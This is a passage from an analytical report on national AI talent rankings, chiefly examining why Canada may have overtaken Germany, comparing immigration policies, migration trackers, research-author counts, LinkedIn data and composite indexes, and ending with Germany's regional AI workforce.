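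Further restrictions may follow. The government has proposed that universities pay $70,000 for every student who takes part in OPT. In the summer it also adopted a rule that would require students to get federal approval to stay longer than four years, but a judge has blocked it for now.

The effect on AI could be large, because 67 per cent of people who complete an AI-related software master's in the United States are not residents, according to Interface. Most students who would have started a two-year master's in autumn 2025 would have begun work in 2027. A later snapshot could therefore support Interface's argument much better than the September 2025 data do, but only if the missing students went to Europe instead of going to Asia or the Gulf or staying at home.

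### The EU–India agreement

The EU and India reached a free trade agreement and a migration framework in January 2026. The framework opens legal routes for Indian professionals in 17 service sectors, including IT and research, and the EU has promised simpler visa applications. Interface expects this to bring more Indian AI workers to Europe.

The agreement was not yet in force when the study came out in April, so it did not contribute to the increase from 7.7 to 8.3 per cent. Any later effect will depend on how the simpler procedures work in practice and on whether Indian engineers find jobs in Europe that compete with those in the United States. Germany may have an advantage because it attracts a growing number of Indian students, who can look for work there after they graduate.

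## Explaining why Canada moved ahead of Germany

Interface doesn't explain how Canada came to have more AI workers than Germany. The most likely reason is the large software workforce that Canada built up over many years, partly through immigration. Most of the policies Canada has announced to attract AI talent are too small or too recent to affect a count from September 2025, and the consulting firm BCG found that Canada was losing ground as a destination for skilled migrants at the time.

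### Immigration routes for skilled workers

Canada selects many of its permanent immigrants by points. Skilled workers apply through Express Entry, an online system that ranks candidates by factors such as age, education, language skills and work experience. The immigration department, IRCC, invites the highest-scoring candidates to apply for permanent residence. It also holds separate invitation rounds for occupations with labour shortages, including science and technology jobs, according to IRCC's *Attracting the world's best talent to fill Canada's labour gaps* (2026). These rounds change who gets invited but don't increase the total number of invitations.

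Employers who want to hire someone from abroad usually need a government assessment of how the hire would affect the Canadian labour market. The Global Talent Stream speeds up both the assessment and the work permit, which can take as little as two weeks, according to *Employer options for streamlined immigration paths for AI professionals*, a guide from the law firm MLT Aikins.

Both routes have probably added to Canada's AI workforce for years, but they can't explain a sudden jump. If Canada was behind Germany in April 2024, it must have gained at least 60,000 AI workers in seventeen months, or about 42,000 a year. *2026-2028 Immigration Levels Plan will include new measures to grant PR* (Shank, 2025) gives Canada's 2025 target for temporary foreign workers as 367,750 across all occupations. If the additional AI workers had all come on temporary permits, each year's arrivals would have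 filled more than one in nine of those places.

Canada has also tried to recruit directly from the United States, with little success. In July 2023, it offered people on the American H-1B visa permits to work for almost any Canadian employer. IRCC received 10,000 applications within two days and had to stop accepting more (IRCC, *Open Work Permit for H-1B Visa Holders*, 2023). But only 1,625 people with the new permit had arrived by December 2024, according to Osman's *Canada makes another run at luring top tech talent from the U.S.* (2025). About 65 per cent of H-1B holders worked in tech, so perhaps 1,000 of the arrivals did, and not all of them in AI. Andres Pelenur, an immigration lawyer in Toronto, told Osman that people in the United States are very keen to stay there and get permanent residence.

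Canada announced several more measures after Interface's second snapshot. The table draws on IRCC's Express Entry guidance, IRCC's *Talent Attraction* (2025) and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026).

| Measure | Announced | Details |
|---|---|---|
| New route for H-1B holders | November 2025 | Faster immigration for workers in research, health care and advanced industries |
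| Recruitment of foreign researchers | November 2025 | About 1,000 academics, with up to 1.7 billion Canadian dollars in funding |
| Express Entry category for researchers | February 2026 | Only for people with work experience in Canada |
| *AI for All*, the new national AI strategy | June 2026 | More funding for AI research chairs and faster entry through the Global Talent Stream |

Some of these measures change less than they seem to. In August 2026, the government was still consulting on whether to give H-1B holders priority, according to CIC News' *Canada unveils four-pronged approach to re-defining top picks for permanent residence*. AI workers could already use the Global Talent Stream before the new strategy, according to Moving2Canada's *Canada AI strategy to fast-track work permits for AI professionals*.

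Recruiting researchers could noticeably enlarge tier 2, where Canada probably has between 12,000 and 14,500 people. If all 1,000 academics worked on deep learning, they would increase that number by 7 or 8 per cent, but many will work in other fields.

### The AI strategy and its institutes

Canada's first national AI strategy, from 2017, focused mainly on research and talent, according to Cultural Policy Hub's *Canada's National AI Strategy*. The country has three national AI institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. Each city has a famous AI pioneer: Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Richard Sutton in Edmonton.

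The institutes are a poor explanation for Canada's lead over Germany because they specialise in tier 2 work, where Canada is probably behind. They do help explain Canada's reputation in AI research.

The institutes also teach non-specialists. Amii trains 125,000 students a year in AI, about as many people as Canada's whole AI talent pool, according to *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), published by the country's industry department, ISED. Interface includes anyone who lists a single skill such as machine learning, so even a small share of these students could raise the Canadian count. But many of them would probably fall into tier 0, where Canada also seems to have fewer people than Germany.

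Demand from ordinary Canadian companies is also an unlikely explanation. Statistics Canada found that only 12 per cent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Among small and medium-sized companies, ISED puts the share at about 8 per cent in Canada and 26 per cent in Germany. Yet Canada has at least twice as many AI workers per inhabitant as Germany. Many of them presumably work at technology companies instead.

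### Software workers and American employers

Canada's digital sector employs about 800,000 people, according to ISED. If Canada's AI total is in the middle of its possible range, about 94,000 people are in tier 1, equivalent to one in eight digital workers. ISED gives no comparable figure for Germany, so it is unclear how much larger Canada's sector is than Germany's relative to each country's size. Still, a big software workforce would produce the pattern in Interface's data, where Canada is ahead in tier 1 and probably behind in tiers 0 and 2.

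Canada's digital workforce is so large that the ranking could also change without anyone starting a new job. Canada's lead over Germany is 14,000 people at the middle of the range. Fewer than 2 per cent of Canada's digital workers could produce a lead of that size by adding an AI skill to their profiles.

Canadian developers have good reason to list AI skills, since AI jobs dominated LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing roles in Canada (Thomas, 2026, *AI Roles Dominate LinkedIn's Latest List of the Fastest-Growing Roles in Canada*). German developers also benefit from listing AI skills, so relabelling could have moved Canada ahead only if it was more common in Canada, and Interface has published no evidence that it was.

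American companies with Canadian offices may have contributed too. An engineer who can't get an American visa can sometimes work for the same company in Toronto or Vancouver. In 2023, IRCC wrote that thousands of high-tech workers had jobs at companies with large operations in both countries, but it didn't say how many of them worked in Canada. The $100,000 H-1B fee may have given companies a new reason to hire in Canada, but it came too late to affect Interface's data.

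### Canada's falling share of skilled migrants

BCG's Top Talent Tracker follows people with at least a bachelor's degree who move to another country. In 2025, Canada fell from the top three destinations to seventh place, according to BCG (2026). Its share of the world's highly skilled migrants dropped by 2.1 percentage points, the largest loss among major destinations. Since 3.3 million people moved that year, 2.1 points equals about 70,000 people.

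A change in method may partly explain the fall. The previous edition, BCG's *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* (2025), found that Canada had lost only 0.8 points, and BCG's accompanying article placed Canada fourth. BCG then revised its method and warns that the new figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

The tracker also counts people who are still studying, according to the Center for Global Development. If fewer foreign students come to Canada, its share of migrants falls immediately, but most of those students would not have joined the AI workforce until they graduated.

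The previous edition is easier to compare with Interface's study because its data end in August 2025, a month before the second snapshot. It gives these changes in each country's share of arrivals:

| Group | Canada (points) | Germany (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly skilled workers | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Science and technology workers | −2.5 | 0.0 |
| AI workers | −1.2 | −0.2 |

Canada lost more than Germany in all three groups. BCG counted 208,000 AI workers who moved, so Canada's loss of 1.2 points is about 2,500 people, and Germany's loss is about 400. The difference of roughly 2,000 people is small for countries with more than 100,000 AI workers each. But the change in arrivals favoured Germany, so it can't explain why Canada moved ahead.

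BCG's June 2026 edition, *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not*, lists Canada and Germany among the ten largest destinations for AI workers. Germany also rose to third place as a destination for people with doctorates in any subject, which could eventually help it in tier 2.

BCG's figures for AI workers need particular caution. In the earlier edition, the number who moved rose by 175,000, or 528 per cent, to 208,000, which implies about 33,000 the year before. In the later edition, the number fell by 43,000 to 315,000, which implies about 358,000 in 2024. The two implied figures cover roughly the same period, but the second is more than ten times the first, although BCG used the same list of AI skills in both editions.

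BCG attributes the 528 per cent increase to people around the world learning AI skills. Its list of skills includes generative AI and large language models, which many people have added to their profiles recently. Interface's list of 11 skills is older and includes neither, which may be why its worldwide total stayed at about 1.6 million. If so, relabelling affected Interface's ranking less than BCG's figures.

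Since BCG also uses Revelio data, both results could contain the same errors, such as too many AI workers placed in Canada.

### How a workforce can grow while arrivals fall

Canada can do worse in BCG's tracker and still rise in Interface's ranking because BCG counts people who move, while Interface counts everyone who works in AI.

Suppose 200,000 AI workers moved between countries last year and 175,000 moved this year. Country A received 5 per cent of them last year and 4 per cent this year, so its arrivals fell from 10,000 to 7,000. Country B received 4 per cent in both years, so its arrivals fell from 8,000 to 7,000.

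| This year | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers at the start | 100,000 | 104,000 |
| Arrivals from abroad | +7,000 | +7,000 |
| Local graduates who start AI jobs | +8,000 | +6,000 |
| People who add AI to their profiles | +7,000 | +4,000 |
| Departures to other countries | −4,000 | −6,000 |
| People who retire or change profession | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| AI workers at the end | 116,000 | 113,000 |

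Country A overtakes Country B even though its arrivals fall by 30 per cent. It gains 2,000 people on Country B from local graduates, 2,000 from keeping more of its workers and 3,000 from relabelling. Together these gains turn a deficit of 4,000 into a lead of 3,000.

The evidence for Canada is strongest on retention. About 310,500 people became permanent residents between January and September 2025, and roughly half of them were former temporary residents, according to IRCC's *2026–2028 Immigration Levels Plan* (2025). A software developer who becomes a permanent resident after three years in Toronto was already part of the workforce, but she can now stay after her work permit expires.

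Many foreign students also become local graduates. Canada planned to admit 305,900 foreign students in 2025, though only some study computing. Those who do, and who stay after graduating, join the AI workforce without being counted as new arrivals that year.

### Tighter limits and moves to the United States

Canada has since sharply cut the number of temporary residents it plans to admit. The totals come from IRCC's *Temporary Resident Targets* (2025), and the figures for students and workers come from Shank.

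| Target for new arrivals | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| International students | 305,900 | 155,000 | −49% |
| Temporary workers | 367,750 | 230,000 | −37% |
| Total | 673,650 | 385,000 | −43% |

The Canadian government wants temporary residents to make up less than 5 per cent of the population by the end of 2027. Its latest plan, from November 2026, keeps the target for new temporary residents at 370,000 a year until 2029, according to Immigration.ca.

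The 2026 cuts can't have affected the September 2025 ranking, but BCG names tighter migration policy in Canada as one reason for the slowdown before then. The full effect on the AI workforce will appear only when the students who didn't come would have graduated.

Canada is also making it easier for some people who already live there to stay. Its provinces and territories can help up to 100,000 workers and family members become permanent residents in 2027, according to IRCC's *Minister Metlege Diab highlights how Canada is working with provinces and territories* (2026). The measure is not specific to AI, and it includes programmes for farm and home care workers.

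Canada's other difficulty is that the United States pays much more. According to the BCG Henderson Institute, BCG's think tank, foreign AI workers in the United States earn on average twice what employers offer in competing countries such as Canada and France. The institute estimates that more than 32,000 foreign AI workers moved to the United States over three years. If one in ten came from Canada, Canada would have lost about 1,500 people between Interface's two snapshots, or around 1 per cent of its AI workforce.

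The real loss could be much larger. The institute seems to define AI workers narrowly, since BCG's tracker counted 315,000 moving worldwide in 2025 alone. Graduates who leave Canada for their first job are also easy to overlook. They never joined the Canadian AI workforce, so their departure slows the count's growth without reducing it.

Canada is also one of the four largest sources of science, technology and AI workers moving to India, and BCG thinks many of them are Indians returning home.

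### The most likely explanation

Canada's large software workforce best explains why the country has so many AI workers for its population. Immigration and retention have probably helped that workforce grow over the years, and the research institutes have contributed a smaller number of specialists. These explanations would hold even if Canada did not overtake Germany recently.

If Canada did move ahead of Germany between April 2024 and September 2025, the cause is much less clear. Canada's share of arriving AI workers was falling faster than Germany's, and its programme for H-1B holders had brought in fewer than 2,000 people. Canadian developers may have added AI skills to their profiles more often than German developers did, or American companies may have expanded their Canadian offices, but both are guesses. A change in Revelio's data or an earlier Canadian lead is still the simpler explanation.

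## Checking the ranking against other counts of AI talent

Other counts also show that Canada has more AI talent per inhabitant than Germany, but several put Germany ahead in total. Germany has about one and a half times as many published AI researchers as Canada. Researchers are a narrower group than Interface's AI workers. The result fits Interface's tiers, in which Germany is probably ahead in deep learning and Canada in software.

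### Elite researchers at one conference

The think tank Carnegie China published *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, on 23 September 2026. It counts anyone with a paper at NeurIPS as elite. NeurIPS is the most selective conference in AI research, and in 2025 it accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors.

Carnegie took the authors' career histories from OpenReview, the platform NeurIPS uses for submissions. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), researchers enter their own degrees and jobs there. Carnegie kept the 10,280 authors (40 per cent of the total) whose histories were complete from first degree to current employer.

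Of these, 4,174 work in China and 3,514 in the United States. Europe without the United Kingdom has 706, South Korea 487, the United Kingdom 312 and Singapore 271, according to the Korean newspaper 헤럴드경제 (*최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위*, 2026). Canada and India are not among these six, so each should have fewer than 271. Germany is part of the European figure.

The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that China's share rose from 27.1 per cent in 2022 to 40.6 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent. Two changes contributed about equally to China's rise. The proportion of authors with a first degree from China grew from 46.3 to 57.4 per cent, and the proportion of those graduates working in China grew from 56.6 to 68.7 per cent. If only the first proportion had changed, China's share would have reached about 34 per cent.

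The falling American share does not mean that researchers are leaving the United States. In Carnegie's sample, 2,300 people with a foreign first degree work there, while only 155 with an American one work abroad. For every American-trained researcher in China, 30 Chinese-trained researchers work in the United States. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) also found that the United States has remained strong in AI by relying on Chinese talent.

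Carnegie's 2022 edition used a random sample of authors, but the new one includes only people who filled in their whole career history. If Chinese-trained researchers do so more often than others, part of the increase comes from the change in method. The Economist found that 51 per cent of NeurIPS authors in 2025 had started out in China, about 6 percentage points less than Carnegie found. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by Ma in the Washington Post.

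China's lead over the United States is more secure. The Economist also counted NeurIPS first authors by the country where they work, and MUFG's bank newsletter *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces the results. China has 2,152 and the United States 1,810, a lead of 19 per cent, exactly the same as Carnegie's. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed every accepted paper and also found that Chinese and American institutions account for much of the conference.

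The Economist's count also lists Canada and Germany separately. Germany is fifth with 210 first authors, behind South Korea and the United Kingdom, and Canada is seventh with 140. The chart appears to show Canada one place ahead of Germany in 2016, so Germany seems to have overtaken Canada at this conference. India is outside the top ten, so it has fewer first authors than Australia, which has 86.

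That seems at odds with Carnegie's conclusion that Europe "has continued to falter". Carnegie bases this conclusion mainly on where researchers trained and on a ranking of institutions. Europe's share of first degrees fell from 7.2 to 6.4 per cent, ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford dropped out of the top group, and Europe kept only 60 per cent of the researchers it trained, compared with 89 per cent in the United States. However, Europe became slightly more attractive as a place to work.

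Carnegie may also undercount Europe. In the Economist's data, Germany, Switzerland and France alone have 24 per cent as many first authors as the United States. In Carnegie's sample, all of Europe except the United Kingdom has 20 per cent as many researchers as the United States. Perhaps fewer Europeans complete their OpenReview profiles, or European institutions supply more first authors than co-authors.

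### Authors and inventors

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, covers a larger group. It uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies people by what they have produced, such as research papers, datasets and new models. Zeki does not cover China.

For 2025, Zeki counted 220,520 authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany, 34,370 in the United Kingdom and 31,450 in Canada. In this count, Germany ranks third and has 54 per cent more authors and inventors than Canada, which ranks fifth.

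Zeki's data is useful because people who publish a model or a paper leave a public record even if they have no LinkedIn account. Germany's low LinkedIn membership should therefore affect its figure much less than it does in counts based on LinkedIn profiles. But Zeki misses most ordinary software developers, who make up the largest part of Interface's talent pool.

Germany's lead is much smaller among people with doctorates. About 26 per cent of the people Zeki found in Germany have one, compared with 37 per cent in Canada, which works out to roughly 12,500 people in Germany and 11,500 in Canada. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because the education of nearly a quarter of the people in Germany is listed as "other".

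Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 includes eight with an author in Germany and five with an author in Canada. These numbers are too small to rank the two countries, but Germany also leads in the other counts.

Zeki's migration figures are also small. In 2025, annual average net flows were −7.1 for Canada and −2.4 for Germany. If these are people per month, Canada lost about 85 people that year and Germany about 30. The American gain fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

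### AI skills on LinkedIn and in job advertisements

LinkedIn publishes the share of its members in each country who count as AI talent. In the 2025 figures reported by Stanford HAI, the share is 1.15 per cent in Germany and 1.01 per cent in both Canada and India. The United States is not among the 15 highest countries, so its share must be below Cyprus's 0.95 per cent. This share is a poor measure of American expertise, because so many Americans in non-technical jobs use LinkedIn.

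Roughly converting LinkedIn's shares into numbers of people reverses the order of Canada and Germany. Interface's 2024 data had 11.1 million German and 17.6 million Canadian profiles from Revelio Labs. Applying those shares to the profile counts gives about 128,000 AI workers in Germany and 178,000 in Canada.

Those numbers leave out anyone without a LinkedIn profile. Germany would have more AI workers than Canada if its AI workers were less than 72 per cent as likely as Canadian ones to have a profile. Across all occupations, Germans are only about 31 per cent as likely as Canadians to have one, so LinkedIn's data do not settle which country has more AI workers.

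The German result of 128,000 is close to Interface's 117,000, but probably by coincidence. Interface's total seems to include an allowance for people without profiles and the 128,000 does not, so LinkedIn must count a wider group as AI talent.

LinkedIn's other measures produce different winners. India leads the world on relative AI skill penetration with a score of 3.0, according to ThePrint (2026). This index compares how common AI skills are among a country's members with the international average. On migration, two charts in Stanford HAI's report contradict each other:

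| Net gain of AI talent per 10,000 LinkedIn members, 2025 | Canada | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of the top 15 countries | 1.23 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Chart of all countries | 0.07 | 1.09 | 0.92 |

Canada attracts much more AI talent than Germany in one Stanford HAI chart and much less in the other. Until HAI corrects or explains the difference, neither chart is evidence about the two countries.

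Job advertisements put Canada well ahead of Germany in demand for AI skills. In 2025, 3.0 per cent of advertisements in Canada asked for AI skills, 2.6 per cent in the United States and 1.1 per cent in Germany, according to Lightcast data in Stanford HAI's report. The OECD's figures for 2022 are 0.54 per cent for Canada, 0.8 per cent for the United States and 0.4 per cent for Germany. Canada's share was about a third higher than Germany's in 2022 and more than two and a half times as high in 2025, though the two sets of figures may use different lists of skills.

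This gives some support to the idea that Canadian demand for AI skills has grown unusually fast, but it does not show that employers filled the jobs. LinkedIn's hiring data suggest a much smaller difference between the two countries. In 2025, AI hiring outpaced overall hiring by about 10 per cent in Canada and by 8 per cent in Germany.

Combining advertisements with employment surveys could give a better headcount. *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries*, an OECD working paper, measures how often advertisements in each occupation ask for AI skills and multiplies the result by the number of people in that occupation:

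AI workforce = sum over all occupations of (employees × AI share of advertisements)

If a country had 500,000 software developers and 10 per cent of advertisements for developers required AI skills, the estimate would be 50,000 AI workers in that occupation. The employee numbers come from official surveys, so missing online profiles do not affect them. But the method assumes that existing workers have the skills employers now ask for, so it would overstate the workforce wherever demand for those skills exceeds supply.

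### The Ataraxis score

The analytics firm Ataraxis ranks Canada second of 32 countries for AI talent, with a score of 58.3. The United States is first with 100, and India is third with 57.6. Germany trails by more than 20 points, according to Mortgage Professional's *Canada, US dominate global AI talent* (2026), a trade magazine article about the index.

A score of 58.3 does not mean that Canada has 58.3 per cent as many AI workers as the United States. Ataraxis combines three separate scores:

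score = 0.40 × workforce capacity + 0.35 × density + 0.25 × service-delivery readiness

| Component | Weight | Canada's score | India's score | Points for Canada | Points for India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce capacity | 40% | 54.7 | 81.9 | 21.9 | 32.8 |
| Density | 35% | 39.9 | 6.6 | 14.0 | 2.3 |
| Service-delivery readiness | 25% | 90 | 90 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Total | 100% | | | 58.3 | 57.6 |

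India has the larger workforce, but Canada ranks narrowly ahead because of its higher density. Cutting the weight on density from 35 to 33 per cent and adding the difference to capacity would put India ahead, 59.1 to 58.6. The choice between those weights is a judgement that facts about the labour market can't settle.

The capacity scores also compress differences in workforce size. India has about 35 times Canada's population. If the density scores are proportional to real density, Canada has six times as many AI workers per inhabitant as India, so India's total is nearly six times Canada's. Yet India's capacity score is only 1.5 times Canada's. Ataraxis probably uses a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling of the workforce adds the same number of points.

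Readiness supplies more of Canada's points than any other component, but it does not measure how many AI workers a country has. It may also explain much of Germany's low score. If Ataraxis found about as many AI workers in Germany as Interface did, Germany and Canada would have similar capacity scores, and Germany's lower density would put it about 7 points behind. The rest of the gap, at least 13 points, would have to come from readiness. This is a guess, because Mortgage Professional does not give Germany's component scores.

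The same article cites a headcount by the property company CBRE, which counted 751,000 AI-skilled technology workers in the United States and Canada in mid-2026, 45 per cent more than a year earlier. That implies about 518,000 in mid-2025, less than half of Interface's total for the two countries a few months later.

### The counts side by side

| Count | Who counts | Data | Date | Canada | Germany | United States | India | China |
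|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | AI workers, from AI-literate staff to researchers | Online profiles | Sept. 2025 | 4th: 117,000 to 145,000 | 5th: 117,000 | 1st: nearly 1 million | 2nd: nearly 1 million | Left out |
| Stanford HAI, from Zeki | Authors and inventors | Papers, data and models | 2025 | 5th: 31,450 | 3rd: 48,520 | 1st: 220,520 | 2nd: 50,460 | Left out |
| Carnegie Endowment | NeurIPS authors with a full career history | OpenReview | 2025 | Under 271 | Part of Europe's 706 | 2nd: 3,514 | Under 271 | 1st: 4,174 |
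| The Economist, in MUFG | First authors at NeurIPS | Conference papers | 2025 | 7th: 140 | 5th: 210 | 2nd: 1,810 | Under 86 | 1st: 2,152 |
| Stanford HAI, from LinkedIn | AI talent as a share of members | LinkedIn | 2025 | 1.01% | 1.15% | Under 0.95% | 1.01% | Not in top 15 |
| Stanford HAI, from Lightcast | Advertisements asking for AI skills | Job advertisements | 2025 | 3.0% | 1.1% | 2.6% | Not given | Not given |
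| Ataraxis, in Mortgage Professional | Composite score | Capacity, density and readiness | 2026 | 2nd: 58.3 | Under 38.4 | 1st: 100 | 3rd: 57.6 | Not given |

India shows most clearly how much the definition of AI talent matters, because its position falls as the definition becomes more selective. In Interface's broad count, it has almost as many AI workers as the United States, but it has 23 per cent as many authors and inventors and less than 5 per cent as many NeurIPS first authors.

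The choice of definition is probably enough to reverse the order of Canada and Germany as well. Interface's tiers already suggested this, and Zeki and the Economist, using other sources, also find more specialists in Germany. Their agreement makes it considerably more likely that Canada is the country behind Germany in tier 2.

In both counts, Germany has about 1.5 times as many people as Canada. If the same ratio held in tier 2, Canada would have around 11,000 deep-learning specialists, slightly below the 12,000 to 14,500 that the American tier 2 share implies.

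Even among researchers, a country's share can depend on how narrowly "elite" is defined. MacroPolo (2019), the think tank that developed Carnegie's method, found that researchers born in China produced about 9 per cent of the most elite work at the 2018 conference but about 25 per cent of the next tier. Carnegie's figures for 2025 cover everyone with an accepted paper, so they do not show which country has the most people at the very top.

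Counts of similar people differ widely by source. Digital Science, a research data company, finds 14,000 active AI researchers in the United States and 51,000 in China, according to 凤凰网. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that China's total is larger than those of the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Zeki's figure for the United States is almost 16 times Digital Science's. Zeki also counts inventors and people who publish models or data, but part of a gap that size must come from how each company decides who is active in AI.

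Leaving out China also moves every other country up. Interface and Zeki both exclude China because of their data, and the United States comes first in both rankings. The United States comes second in the two NeurIPS counts, which include China.

Dividing by population changes the order again. The table shows how many people Germany's AI talent pool has for every 100 in Canada's, first in total and then adjusted for Germany's population, which is about twice as large.

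| Measure | Germany's total (Canada = 100) | Germany per inhabitant (Canada = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Interface, all AI workers | 81 to 100 | 40 to 50 |
| Zeki, authors and inventors | 154 | 76 |
| The Economist, NeurIPS first authors | 150 | 75 |

Canada has more AI talent per inhabitant than Germany in every row. This is the best-supported difference between the two countries because it does not depend on online profiles or on a particular definition of AI talent. Canada leads in total numbers only in broad counts that use profile data.

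The adjustment matters just as much for larger countries. China has about 1.5 NeurIPS first authors per million inhabitants, fewer than Germany's 2.5, Canada's 3.4 or the United States' 5.3. Singapore has about 26. These figures give some indication of how research-intensive a country is, but a laboratory in Singapore still has far fewer local candidates than one in Beijing.

### Do top researchers or broad skills matter more?

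Ma and Yang see the contest over the best AI models as a contest for elite researchers. One of Ma's examples is Kaiming He, who studied in Beijing and Hong Kong and then joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. While there, he and his co-authors published a paper on ResNet, a method for training neural networks with very many layers. Nature found that it was the most-cited paper of this century, and almost every generative AI model now uses its central idea. Thousands more developers applying older methods could not have had the same effect.

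The leading American laboratories also depend on small groups of exceptional researchers. The Chinese summary of Ma's article cites a leaked list in which half the original members of Meta's superintelligence team came from China. Such researchers are hard to replace because training them takes decades. China awarded about 1.7 million science and engineering bachelor's degrees in 2020, against 500,000 in the United States, so its top researchers also come from a much larger pool of graduates.

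A country can spread AI skills widely without producing such an elite. *Benchmarking Türkiye’s AI Workforce Readiness* (Fatima, Ozen and Raju, 2026) uses LinkedIn data to describe this outcome in Türkiye, where AI capability has spread broadly but the country lacks depth and specialisation and does not keep enough of its advanced talent.

Elite researchers alone don't determine which country leads in AI. China now has more NeurIPS authors than the United States, but Carnegie still describes American laboratories as leading and Chinese ones as following closely. American funding is one likely reason. Private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's, according to Etzioni in *AI’s annual physical surfaces one big surprise*.

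Counts of conference papers may also miss many of the people who build the best models. Stanford HAI reports that companies contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those from 2024, while their share of important new models kept growing. Google fell from first to seventh in Carnegie's ranking of institutions over a similar period. If company researchers are publishing less, Carnegie's figures understate American strength.

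Companies everywhere could also use published ideas such as ResNet without employing the people who developed them. On this view, a country gains more from having many people who can apply new methods than from having the few who invent them.

The IMF's *Picture This* (2026) argues that national success depends on workforces that are ready to use AI. Its index of how well countries equip workers with new skills puts Ireland, Finland and Denmark at the top, with the United States ninth and Germany tenth of 23. Patrick Poulin, head of the recruitment company Randstad in Canada, thinks the main limit on AI use there is a shortage of people who can put AI systems into operation.

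The United States is the best example of a gap between inventing AI and using it. It has the most researchers in Zeki's count and by far the most investment, but only 28.3 per cent of its population used AI in the second half of 2025, which put it 24th in the world. Etzioni, a computer scientist, wrote that that 24th place shocked him.

Interface's densities allow a rough test of whether broad talent does better. The usage figures come from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, as reported by Stanford HAI.

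| Country | AI workers per 1,000 inhabitants | Population using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6.94 | 60.9% |
| Ireland | 4.19 | 44.6% |
| Switzerland | 3.25 | 34.8% |
| Canada | 2.8 to 3.5 | 35.0% |
| Israel | 3.10 | 36.1% |
| United States | about 2.9 | 28.3% |
| Netherlands | 2.56 | 38.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2.1 | 38.9% |
| Germany | 1.4 | 28.6% |
| Italy | 1.0 | 27.8% |
| France | about 0.4 | 44.0% |

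Countries with many AI workers for their size tend to have wider AI use. The United States and France are clear exceptions, although Interface's figure for France is one of its least reliable. The pattern doesn't show that AI workers cause wider use. Stanford HAI finds that use rises with national income, and rich countries can afford more specialists and more software.

Most people who use a chatbot at work don't need an AI specialist. Specialists matter more when a company wants to connect AI to its own data or production. Canada has a large supply of them, but in a spring 2026 survey, only 19.2 per cent of Canadian businesses had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous year. That was three times the share in 2024.

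The two views apply to different stages, building AI models and using them. Given enough money and computing power, a few thousand researchers strongly influence who builds the most advanced models. Developers and data specialists have more influence on how much progress other companies make in using those models.

Whether Canada or Germany ranks fourth matters less than it first seems. Together they have 350 NeurIPS first authors, fewer than a fifth of the American number, so neither is close to leading in elite research. Putting AI to use depends on the supply of skilled people relative to the size of the economy, and by that measure Canada would be well ahead of Germany even if it had stayed fifth.

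## Using the result to decide policy in Germany

Germany's fifth place doesn't show what the government should change. Interface's figures on locations, employers and women are more useful, although several of them contradict each other and they cover only the supply of workers. The ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, sees larger problems in Germany's small technology sector, its slow administration and its schools.

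The government has nevertheless made a rank its goal: in August 2026, it wanted Germany to become number three in AI, according to *Bundesregierung will bei KI aufholen* (2026). How close Germany is depends on the measure. It is already third in Zeki's count of authors and inventors, which leaves out China, and fifth in Interface's ranking. It is seventh by number of AI companies, according to *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa* (2026), a report by EFI, the government's expert commission on research and innovation.

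A country can also rise in Interface's ranking without getting better at AI. According to Interface, Volkswagen's internal AI training has reached 130,000 employees, which is more people than Germany's AI talent pool. Canada's lead over Germany is 14,000 people at the middle of its possible range. If each German profile counts as about 4.4 people, about 3,200 Volkswagen employees in Germany could close that gap by adding "artificial intelligence" to their profiles.

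### Large numbers in the south, high density in Berlin

In *Germany's AI Divide*, Interface breaks the German total down by state, city and industry. The table combines its figures with state populations.

| State | AI workers (about) | Per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Bavaria | 29,500 | 2.2 |
| Baden-Württemberg | 24,500 | 2.2 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 20,000 | 1.1 |
| Berlin | 15,000 | 4.1 |

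The three states with the most AI workers have 63 per cent of Germany's total. The city-states of Berlin, Hamburg and Bremen have the highest densities of AI workers. Interface warns that a national programme will favour the big industrial states if it follows headcounts and the cities if it follows density.

North Rhine-Westphalia stands out more than Berlin does because it has the largest economy of any German state but only half Bavaria's density of AI workers. At Bavaria's density, it would have about 40,000 AI workers, and the additional 20,000 would probably put Germany ahead of Canada.

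Bavaria's Hightech Agenda put €5.5 billion into 1,000 new professorships and 13,000 university places, many of them in AI. Interface cites the programme and the state's large companies among the reasons for Bavaria's lead, but it has no figures from before the programme to separate their effects.

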